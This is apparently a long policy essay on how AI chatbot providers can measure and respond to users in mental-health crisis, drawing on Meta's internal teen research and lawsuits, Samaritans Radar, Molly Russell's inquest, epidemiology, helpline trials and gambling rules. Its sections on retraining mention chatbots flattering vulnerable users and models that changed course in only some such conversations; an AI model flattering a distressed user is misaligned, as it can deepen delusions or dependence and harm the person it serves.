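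An AI provider that copied Facebook's system would lose one of Facebook's clues about whether someone means what they write, because a chatbot conversation has no worried friends commenting on it. But the provider may know more about the user's own thoughts, since people tell chatbots things that they wouldn't post. The provider should decide before launch how to measure whether people are better off, because once the system is running, the easiest figure to collect is the number of police visits, which is also the least informative.

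### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, the charity that runs Britain's best-known crisis line, tried alerting friends instead. On 29 October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users who worried about missing a cry for help. The app checked the tweets of everyone the user followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". If it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

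The Samaritans app checked people's tweets without their consent and without telling them. Within days, about 3,000 people had signed up, and the app was monitoring some 1.6 million accounts. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public. Critics, many of whom had mental health problems themselves, replied that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when a target was at their weakest, and that they would have to stop talking openly on Twitter. Samaritans first offered people a way to opt out, then suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it for good the following March. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, concluded that the app had risked causing distress and probably didn't comply with data protection law.

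The Samaritans app ran for nine days, which was too short to show whether it had helped anyone. It failed because Samaritans had asked the wrong people for permission. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake with a family subscription if it let the person who pays choose to receive alerts about the other adults on the account. The adult whose conversations would trigger an alert should decide whether the provider may send one and to whom, and should be able to exclude a follower, relative or former partner who might use it against them.

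### What Meta knew about teenagers

Meta's research on teenagers is the closest precedent for an aggregate finding that a product harms its users. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers traced them to Instagram.

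Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, and that only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had had suicidal thoughts that they felt started on Instagram. Both sides were describing the same answers with different denominators. Facebook's correction was fair, but on a service with 50 million teenage users, 1% would be 500,000 people. The teenagers' own opinions about the cause are also weaker evidence than a trial would be.

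A month later, Arturo Béjar sent Meta's leaders better numbers. He had run Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee, lists results from a company survey that asked users aged 13 to 15 about the previous seven days. Bullies had targeted 21.8% of them, and 39.4% had felt worse after comparing themselves with others. The survey first suggested that 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances, but the researchers later lowered the figure to 13%.

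The Record put the survey's size at about 238,000 users. It asked each person about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22. The survey had weaknesses despite its size. A third of respondents quit before the question about their age, and the correction from 24.4% to 13% shows how wrong an early estimate can be. Béjar also told executives that 51% of users had a bad experience every week. This appears to be the share who reported at least one of their five problems. The list included seeing too many adverts and having trouble posting a picture, so the figure is a poor measure of serious harm.

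The survey was more useful for showing what to fix. About 69% of those who reported recent sexual advances had received them in private messages, and 94% of the advances came from strangers. Meta could have acted on that by restricting strangers' messages to teenagers, without identifying which of them had complained. The researchers also surveyed a group of users from whom Instagram had withheld that half-year's safety changes. Of the problems they compared, the changes had reduced only two, disturbing violence and difficulty posting. The company therefore had early evidence that most of its fixes weren't noticeably helping.

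Publicly, Meta instead reported prevalence, its term for how often people saw content that broke its rules. Béjar testified that only 1% of users who had a bad experience reported the content, and that Instagram removed it in 2% of those cases, or for two in every 10,000 people affected. In his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported involved no broken rule. An AI provider that measures only how often its model breaks the rules could make the same error, because a reply can follow every rule and still make a particular user worse.

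Béjar says that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received sexual advances. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg never replied. Two years later, Béjar still couldn't find a way for a teenager to report a sexual advance as such. Meta's spokesman told The Washington Times (2023) that the company had introduced more than 30 tools to keep teenagers and families safe. In September 2025, Béjar and several academic researchers published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and rated 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented how the tools worked.

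Meta eventually made one large change for every teenager. In September 2024 it began moving them into "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager follows or already knows. According to a plaintiffs' brief that *Time* reported in November 2025, Meta's researchers had recommended private accounts in 2019, but its growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. If the brief is right, Meta took five years to make the change even though it knew whom the change would protect and how many users it expected to lose.

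### The research in court

Four cases had produced a verdict or a settlement by the end of October 2026.

| Case | Claim | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, first trial | Negligence towards one young woman | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages | Meta has appealed, and YouTube said it would |
| Los Angeles, second trial | Harm to another plaintiff's mental health | Meta settled during jury selection | Snap was left as the only defendant |
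| New Mexico | Consumer protection and public nuisance | $375 million from the jury and $567 million from the judge | Meta said it would appeal |
| States' federal case | Deception, addictive design and children's privacy | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with no admission of wrongdoing | Part of the sum depends on Meta's rivals |

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found in March that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her injuries. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to avoid a Section 230 defence. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge refused to overturn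 the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. Meta avoided the second trial by settling with the plaintiff, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta one day before the verdict for Kaley. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the jurors decided that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about their sexual exploitation. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added the further $567 million, on the ground that Meta was a public nuisance, as Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*, explains. (New Mexico's other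 large award against the company, the subject of PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), concerned Facebook's privacy claims.)

Kaley had to prove that the companies had injured her in particular. New Mexico could sue over harm to children in general, so it could make fuller use of Meta's aggregate research. It won about 157 times as much as Kaley did. The judge set aside $420 million to treat young people, which can be done without identifying those Instagram had hurt. He also ordered Meta to limit how its chatbots can interact with children.

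The larger group of states centred their case on what Meta knew. Their lawyer told a federal jury in Oakland that the company had hidden its knowledge of harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360, *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*). Béjar, who testified on the first day, said executives were well aware of "significant harms" and repeatedly failed to make changes that would have a measurable effect (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). Meta denied wrongdoing.

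Meta settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial began. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) traces the lawsuit back to the 2021 newspaper reports, so the leaked research helped start the case as well as supplying evidence for it. Meta will pay over ten years, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, but it guaranteed only $12 billion of the $17 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that the other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Every teenager on Instagram and Facebook will get limits on late-night access and daily use, hidden "like" counts by default, and the option of a feed in date order.

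An AI provider should notice that the states faulted Meta for the difference between what it had measured and what it told the public. If Meta had published Béjar's survey, the states could hardly have accused it of hiding those figures, but it would still have had to explain why it did so little in response.

### Changes for everyone after Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest, where people collect images, had emailed her a selection headed "10 depression pins you might like".

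Pinterest's software could send Molly that email without any employee knowing about her. It had inferred what held her attention and used the inference to bring her back. Pinterest would have struggled to argue that it couldn't have helped her without knowing who she was, because its system was already treating her differently from other users. The same applies to a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations. If the provider can use a stored detail, such as the user's loneliness, to make replies warmer, it can also use it to make them safer, without any employee learning the user's name.

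At the inquest in September 2022, a Pinterest executive apologised and admitted that the site hadn't been safe when Molly used it. A Meta executive apologised for posts that had broken Instagram's rules, but defended others as a way for people to express themselves. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm "while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content", and that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". An inquest doesn't decide who is legally liable, so this test was easier to meet than the one in a negligence suit. But the coroner's conclusion allowed that she may already have been ill and that the platforms may have made her worse.

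Both companies had changed their products by then, mostly after Molly's father spoke to the BBC in January 2019. The next month Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm and stopped showing milder ones, such as healed scars, in searches and recommendations. It later extended the ban to drawings and memes. Pinterest blocked results for searches about self-harm and showed helplines instead. In 2019 it also began offering short exercises for managing distress to people who searched for terms such as "stress quotes". It didn't link use of the exercises to people's accounts or choose adverts based on it. This approach is a good model for a chatbot because it lets users accept help without creating a record that they needed it.

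Pinterest said in 2019 that user reports of self-harm content had fallen 88% in a year. This is encouraging, but Béjar's survey suggests very few people report what upsets them. Outside researchers have found three weaknesses in measures of this kind.

Changing the search page helps only people who search. Florian Arendt and colleagues surveyed young American adults in 2018 and found that 43% had seen self-harm content on Instagram, most of them by accident. An AI provider that responds only to the word "suicide" would miss a user whose delusions develop from a conversation about physics.

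People also learn to avoid blocked words. In 2012, Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts and found that users had switched to misspellings, such as "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap". Posts with the new spellings attracted more likes and comments, and their content was more extreme. Chatbot users can similarly present a question about methods as research for a novel.

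A rule helps only if the company enforces it. In 2024 Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, set up a private network of fake Instagram accounts and shared 85 pieces of self-harm content of increasing severity. Instagram removed none of them in a month. Meta replied that it had removed 12 million pieces of such content in the first half of that year, 99% of them before anyone complained. Both statements can be true because the 99% covers only the content Meta removed.

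### Why a company might stop looking

Meta's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company would have been better off without the research. The 2021 leaks helped start the states' lawsuit, and Béjar's survey gave the states some of their most damaging figures.

Some evidence suggests that Meta withheld findings about harm to its users. According to a court filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, the company ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filing says Meta then ended the project and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the result. One employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. He may have been right, since people who give up Facebook for a study may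 expect to feel better, but that would be a reason to run a better study.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta couldn't keep some of its lawyers' messages confidential. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta called this routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any research. A month earlier, former Meta researchers had told the Senate that lawyers interfered with studies of children in virtual reality. Meta answered that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. That number doesn't show whether researchers could ask the questions most likely to produce bad news.

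A company can also avoid learning about individual users. ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026) reports Béjar's testimony about children under 13, whom Meta's rules exclude. Under American children's privacy law, many duties start only when a company actually knows that a user is under 13.

Most of this evidence comes from plaintiffs and former employees of a single company, and it doesn't show how often other companies make the same choice. OpenAI's February 2026 update on mental health gave no new rates of distress. Several families had sued OpenAI by then, but nothing public shows that the lawsuits were the reason for the omission.

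Public anger, like lawsuits, can deter companies from studying whether they harm users. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment in which it had shown 689,003 people either slightly fewer cheerful posts or slightly fewer gloomy ones for a week, to see whether their own posts changed. The public was furious, even though Facebook constantly adjusted its feed without studying the effects. In experiments published in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A provider that tests whether its model harms people may therefore face more anger than one that releases its model untested.

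A made-up example shows how strong the legal incentive could be. Suppose that a product injures 1,000 people a year, and that each successful claim costs the company $3 million. Without internal research, 1% of those people win, which costs $30 million. With research that proves the company knew, 5% win, which costs $150 million. If the company uses the research to prevent half the injuries, it still pays $75 million, more than if it had never looked. In general, if p₀ is the share who win without the research, p₁ the share who win with it, and r the share of injuries that the company prevents, research saves the company money only if

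(1 − r) × p₁ < p₀

Here the research would pay for itself only if the company prevented more than 80% of the injuries. This calculation leaves out the cost of the fix and the fines for deceiving the public, which can be far larger than individual claims. Lawmakers can change the result by raising p₀, so that ignorance costs more, or by lowering p₁ for companies that act on what they find.

### Requiring research, or protecting it

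Béjar wants regulators to make social media companies measure how many teenagers receive unwanted sexual advances and publish the figure every quarter, for example alongside their financial results. "Nothing gets changed unless it is measured," he told the Senate. If every company has to run the same survey, no company can gain by not asking, and a bad figure no longer suggests that a company was unusually careless. He recommends basing the measures on what users say happened to them, which a company would find harder to manipulate than a count of rule violations.

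The EU already requires the largest platforms to assess such risks, but a company that writes its own assessment can choose flattering definitions, so outsiders should set some of the questions. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which American senators first proposed in 2021 and Congress hasn't passed, would let independent researchers with approved projects obtain data from platforms. Companies often object that this would expose users, but Béjar says his teams at Facebook regularly worked with outside academics without breaching anyone's privacy.

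Meta's settlement with the states offers a narrower form of access. An independent auditor has access to the company's raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who welcomes the audits but points out that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the states' judgment of the data without seeing it themselves.

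The other approach is to protect companies that study harm. American hospitals can send analyses of their own mistakes to approved patient safety organisations. Under a 2005 law, patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain their medical records. Drug companies must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, but its rules let them do so without admitting that the drug was the cause.

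If the law had fully protected Meta's research, the juries might never have seen it, and the company could have gone on studying the harm without reducing it. A better rule would protect a provider only if it sent its findings to a regulator within a fixed time, published the main figures and the method, and made reasonable changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for polluters. It can waive much of the fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it, normally within 21 days, and promptly corrects it.

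For an AI provider, the protection should cover the analysis but not the facts it is based on. A bereaved family could still obtain the user's conversations, any flags on the account and the record of how staff responded. The provider's memo estimating how many other users were in the same danger would stay out of the family's lawsuit if the regulator had received it in time. If the provider had kept the memo to itself, the family could show it to the jury.

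## Choosing between product-wide changes, help in the conversation and outreach

A provider that learns some of its users are vulnerable has to decide how to respond. Doctors face a similar choice when they can either protect the few people most likely to fall ill or lower everyone's risk a little. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985).

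A product-wide change, such as retraining the model, is a population strategy. Targeted outreach is a high-risk strategy, because it singles out an account to contact the user, a relative or the emergency services. An in-conversation response falls somewhere between them, because one user's words trigger it but nobody has to learn who that user is.

### Many small risks and a few large ones

In one of Rose's examples, women of 40 and over were at least 18 times as likely as women under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But women under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while women of 40 and over had only 13%. A programme for older mothers alone would have missed most cases.

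High-risk strategies also depend on predictions, which are often poor. In a British heart study that Rose cites, the 2% of men who looked most at risk had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, but the other 98% had 88% of the heart attacks. Suicide is also hard to predict. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who killed themselves within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact.

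Suppose 2 million of a provider's 100 million users are especially susceptible, perhaps because they are isolated or have had psychosis before. For each of them, the chance that the chatbot will cause a crisis this year is 1 in 1,000. For each of the other 98 million, it is 1 in 20,000. The susceptible users will have 2,000 crises and everyone else will have 4,900, so even perfect protection for the susceptible users would leave 71% of the crises.

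A product-wide change prevents more crises than targeted help if

a > c × s × b

Here a is the fraction by which the product-wide change cuts everyone's risk, and b is the fraction by which targeted help cuts the risk of those who receive it. The share of susceptible users the provider finds is s, and the share of all crises that occur among susceptible users is c. If the provider finds 80% of susceptible users and halves their risk, the product-wide change prevents more crises if it cuts everyone's risk by more than about 12%. If susceptible users' risk were 1 in 200, they would have 67% of the crises, and the product-wide change would have to cut everyone's risk by more than 27%.

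No provider has published the figures this formula needs. Rose's argument is probably strongest for users who aren't yet in crisis, because nobody can tell which of them will be. It is weaker for people planning suicide tonight, because the danger is already concentrated in them and a slightly better model may do too little to help. Rose thought that many diseases would need both strategies for a long time, but that finding and removing the causes should come first.

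Causes that affect everyone are hard to find. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, so no study confined to Scotland could show whether soft water raised the death rate from heart disease. A provider that gives all its users the same model has a similar problem. If it compares users who had a breakdown with users who didn't, it may learn that the first group were lonelier but miss that the model flattered both groups.

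Rose also warned that a measure for everyone brings little benefit to each person, so a small harm can outweigh it. In one large trial, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. Rose therefore asked for less proof when a measure removes something abnormal, such as smoke, than when it adds something new, such as a drug. By that test, a provider needs little evidence to remove flattery that its own training put into the model. It needs better evidence before adding protections such as time limits and automatic warnings, which could also do harm.

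### What retraining has achieved

OpenAI published detailed results for its October 2025 update, which changed ChatGPT's default model.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Automated test, share of replies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
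| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good reply to teach the model and to grade it, so its own scores may overstate the improvement. The clinicians' ratings are probably a better guide, though the clinicians also worked with OpenAI and judged replies to conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

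OpenAI didn't say how common bad replies had been in live traffic, so nobody outside the company can convert the percentages into numbers of people. If 10% of the 1.2 million users in its weekly suicide estimate had been getting a bad reply, a 65% fall would spare 78,000 of them each week. If 1% had, it would spare 7,800.

All of these figures measure what ChatGPT wrote. They don't show whether fewer users were suicidal a month later or whether anyone called a friend. A user may find a reply cold even though a clinician approves of it, or recover after a reply that no clinician would approve.

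Later results have the same limit. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-message test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In a harder test, Anthropic had the models continue real conversations on these subjects from the middle, including some that older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%.

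The models did much worse when Anthropic ran the same kind of test on conversations in which Claude may have been flattering the user. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and then reduced this tendency in Opus. A product-wide change therefore has a drawback even when it works, because the model will also argue more with people who are well.

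Break reminders, which OpenAI also introduced for long sessions, are less intrusive but probably weak. In 2014 Michael Auer and colleagues studied an online casino that showed players a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. Players stopped at that point in 45 of 4,205 such sessions, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the message was introduced. That is nine times as many, but players still carried on in about 99% of sessions.

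A firm daily limit would stop more people, including a novelist or programmer who uses the chatbot all day. A provider can set the limit as a default that adults can turn off, but the users who most need it may be the first to turn it off.

### Help triggered by what the user writes

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, lists six common ways providers respond within a conversation. They range from referring the user to a crisis hotline to using therapeutic techniques such as "grounding". In OpenAI's published example of grounding, ChatGPT asks a frightened user to name five things he can see and four he can touch, then to breathe slowly.

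On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. If it finds them, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner without consequences for their accounts. The banner can also lead to a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through dangerous moments. Users write it anonymously in about five minutes on the website of Koko, a non-profit that never sees their conversations.

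Anthropic says it would rather offer help that someone doesn't need than miss someone who does. That is a reasonable policy for a banner people can close with one click. Once the banner has appeared, it isn't shown again for about two hours. This spares users repeated warnings, but if someone dismisses the banner at midnight and becomes much worse at one o'clock, only Claude's own replies can direct him to help. Letting the banner reappear sooner when what the user writes changes sharply would fix this.

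OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations to a safer model. This helps users who have chosen an older, more flattering one, but the chatbot's manner may change just after they have confided in it. In September 2025 some subscribers complained that OpenAI was switching them from GPT-4o without telling them. A provider should tell users about the switch and give the new model their earlier messages, so that they don't have to explain themselves again.

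### Whether people use the helplines

Search engines and social media sites have displayed crisis lines for years, yet little evidence shows that this helps. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, note that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether Google's prompt affects helpline use. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, many people clicked an advert offering help although Google had probably shown them a hotline banner above it. The researchers concluded that the banner wasn't enough, but some of those people may have wanted a different kind of help.

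The most relevant trial took place in 2017 on Koko, then a company with an app where users helped one another with stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock report in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019) that Koko randomly divided 39,450 new users into two groups. Software flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. Koko then asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use it, and only 22% said "very likely".

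The others could choose from a menu of reasons for holding back. Of these users, 53% just wanted to chat and 43% didn't want anyone to call the police. Koko gave a short answer to each reason, for example that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. When Koko asked some hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group.

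This is encouraging, but only 41% of the flagged users answered the later questions. If none of the others used a crisis service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%. The users reported their own behaviour, and one of the researchers was a co-founder of Koko. Because both groups saw the list of services, the trial can't show whether a plain list, which is roughly what a banner offers, helps.

A Dutch trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), found no such effect. The researchers recruited people who had taken a suicide helpline's online self-test, had severe suicidal thoughts and didn't expect to call. Half received a message that addressed their reason for not calling, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and the rest received general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7%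 of the second used the link to the helpline. The first group said they were more likely to make contact later, so measuring only intentions would have made the message look successful.

The trials differ in several ways. The Dutch one excluded people who already expected to call, and it measured immediate clicks rather than participants' reports about the following hours. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that friendlier wording will send more people to a helpline. A call also doesn't always lead to treatment. In an American study included in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of the suicidal and other crisis callers whom a hotline had referred to mental health care went on to use it.

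### Distress that comes out slowly

A banner can appear only if the classifier detects signs of distress, and many people never state their distress outright. Peart, Hafner and Rocher tested whether models respond differently when the signs appear gradually. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". One version included all five in the last message, while the other introduced them one at a time.

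| Model | Met the support workers' standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out, but their standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The workers usually wanted a firmer response, and sometimes wanted the model to put the task aside. Peart and colleagues also scored only the reply to the last message, so a model that suggested seeing a doctor at message 11 and did not repeat the suggestion would apparently get no credit for it.

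The researchers tested the models in June and July 2026 without the instructions, classifiers and memory that a provider adds to its product, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. But the comparison still exposes a weakness in tests that state the distress plainly. A provider could run the same kind of test by taking each crisis conversation its model handles well, spreading the signs over 20 messages and checking whether the model still detects them.

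### The options in numbers

In round numbers, the made-up provider from earlier has 100 million weekly users, of whom 62,500 are in crisis. Its classifier flags 50,000 of them, misses 12,500 and wrongly flags 100,000 other people.

| | Product-wide change | Banner | Staff review, then outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in crisis it could reach | 62,500 | 50,000 | At most 50,000 |
| People in crisis it misses | None | 12,500 | At least 12,500 |
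| Other people affected | Nearly 100 million | 100,000 see a needless message | 100,000 have a conversation read |
| Staff time for each week's flags | None | None | 25,000 hours |
| Who learns about the user | Nobody | Nobody | A reviewer, and perhaps a relative or the police |

The 25,000 hours assume ten minutes per flag and would occupy about 625 full-time staff. The provider would need 125 staff at two minutes per flag and 1,875 at thirty.

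The product-wide change reaches only 25% more people already in crisis than the banner. The banner will therefore do more good for this group if each person it reaches is more than 1.25 times as likely to benefit as someone reached by the product-wide change. If the classifier caught only 40% of people in crisis, that threshold would rise to 2.5 times. More importantly, changing the product also protects people whose crisis hasn't begun.

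A provider can reach people without helping them. If the 50,000 responded like Koko's users, a short exchange about their reasons for holding back would lead about 2,200 more of them to use a crisis service than a plain list would, assuming that everyone who didn't answer Koko's questions didn't use one. If they responded like the Dutch volunteers, the exchange would lead to no increase. Many people also don't respond to outreach. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers sent direct messages to 12,486 Chinese social media users whose comments a model had flagged, and about a third completed an assessment. At that rate, about 17,000 of the 50,000 would complete one.

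The amount of review needed depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. The next table is based on the same 62,500 people in crisis and the assumption that the classifier catches 80% of them.

| Specificity | False alarms | Flags in total | Share of flags that are real | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 60,000 | 83% | 250 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 33% | 625 |
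| 99% | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 5% | 4,375 |

Koko's classifier had a specificity of 98%, which was good enough for an app where crises were common, but on this service it would wrongly flag about 2 million people a week.

The provider can use different thresholds for different responses, showing the banner at a low score and sending only the highest-scoring conversations to staff. Suppose 12,000 conversations pass the higher threshold and 10,000 of them are real cases. Fifty reviewers could read them all, and only 2,000 people would have a conversation read by mistake. The other 40,000 people the classifier caught would still see the banner.

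A new warning that takes each of 100 million users five seconds a week takes about 139,000 hours a week in total, more than five times what the reviewers would spend. A five-second banner shown to 150,000 people takes about 208 hours. A provider should therefore show a warning to everyone only if a narrower one would miss too many people, though this doesn't mean that five-second delays can outweigh a death.

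The privacy advantage of a banner also depends on whether the software discards the flag after showing the banner. If it stores every flag under the user's account, the provider has a list of suicidal users, even if no employee has opened it.

### How gambling rules combine the approaches

Britain's online gambling rules combine limits for everyone with checks on individuals. Since April 2025 nobody may stake more than £5 on one spin of an online slot game, and since May 2025 the limit for people aged 18 to 24 has been £2. Operators don't need to know who has a gambling problem to apply either limit. They must also monitor each customer's account for signs of harm and act on them. Once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days, the operator must check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy.

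An AI provider could follow the same order, starting with limits that require no judgment about the individual, then adding stronger protection for a group at greater risk, and reviewing an individual only after a definite trigger. That review would also begin with a light check, as in gambling, where the operator checks public records before asking anyone for bank statements.

Gambling researchers have also argued over Rose's theory. Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated in 2016 that people at low or moderate risk of problem gambling suffered about 85% of gambling harm in Victoria, Australia, because there were so many of them. Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King objected that such estimates can add up minor harms, such as regret, until they outweigh severe ones. A provider could make the same mistake if it counted a disappointing conversation and a psychotic episode as one harm each.

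The comparison with gambling is limited in two ways. A limit on stakes directly limits how fast someone can lose money, but chatbots have no equivalent unit to cap. Time is a poor substitute, since one user may write harmlessly for six hours while another may receive a dangerous reply in the first minute. Gambling operators also have to verify customers' identities before anyone can bet, so they already know who someone is when they carry out individual checks. An AI provider would first have to find out who the user is.

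### Testing a change without identifying anyone

A randomised trial like the one described earlier doesn't require names. Koko gave each new account a random code, turned the code into a number and assigned the account to a trial group based on whether the number was odd or even. It didn't record anyone's age, sex or name.

The provider should assign each account, rather than each conversation, to one version of the model for the whole trial, because dependence and delusions build up over weeks. The software has to recognise accounts from week to week to count what happens in each group, but analysts see only the totals for the two groups.

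If a random trial isn't possible, the provider can release the change in one country at a time. Suppose that the rate of flagged users falls from 0.150% to 0.130% in Spain, which gets the new model first, and from 0.150% to 0.142% in Italy, which doesn't have it yet. The new model can't explain Italy's fall of 0.008 percentage points, so the provider should attribute only the remaining 0.012 points of Spain's fall to the model. This estimate assumes that nothing else, such as a holiday or a celebrity's suicide, affected only one of the countries, so the provider should repeat the comparison as more countries get the model.

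Besides flagged rates, the provider can measure three outcomes without names:

- **Use of helplines.** The provider gives each group a different web link to the same crisis service, which reports how many people arrived through each. The Dutch trial counted use of its link without collecting names or internet addresses.
- **Distress.** A random sample from each group answers a few questions, and the software stores the answers with the group but not the account. If 4% of one group and 3.8% of the other reported recent suicidal thoughts, the provider would need about 150,000 answers from each to be fairly sure that the difference wasn't chance.
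- **Deaths.** Official statistics can show whether suicides fell where the new model arrived first, but only if the effect is very large. A region of 10 million people has about 900 suicides a year at the world's average rate. If a quarter of its people used the chatbot, and the change cut their suicides by 10%, the region would have about 22 fewer. Chance alone can easily move the total by 60.

The questionnaire is probably the most useful, although the people at highest risk may be the least likely to answer it. On Koko, 51% of those who didn't answer the later questions were at high risk, compared with 46% of those who did. The provider should compare response rates between the groups, because otherwise a model that drives away its unhappiest users would appear to have helped them.

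Even an anonymous trial needs safeguards. Koko's users had agreed to general terms that allowed research, but nobody asked them about this trial. Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should know. The Dutch researchers asked for consent first. A provider can at least announce that it runs these tests and let people opt out. Someone outside the product team should also see the totals every week and have the power to stop the trial if one group is doing worse.

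### How over-blocking shows itself

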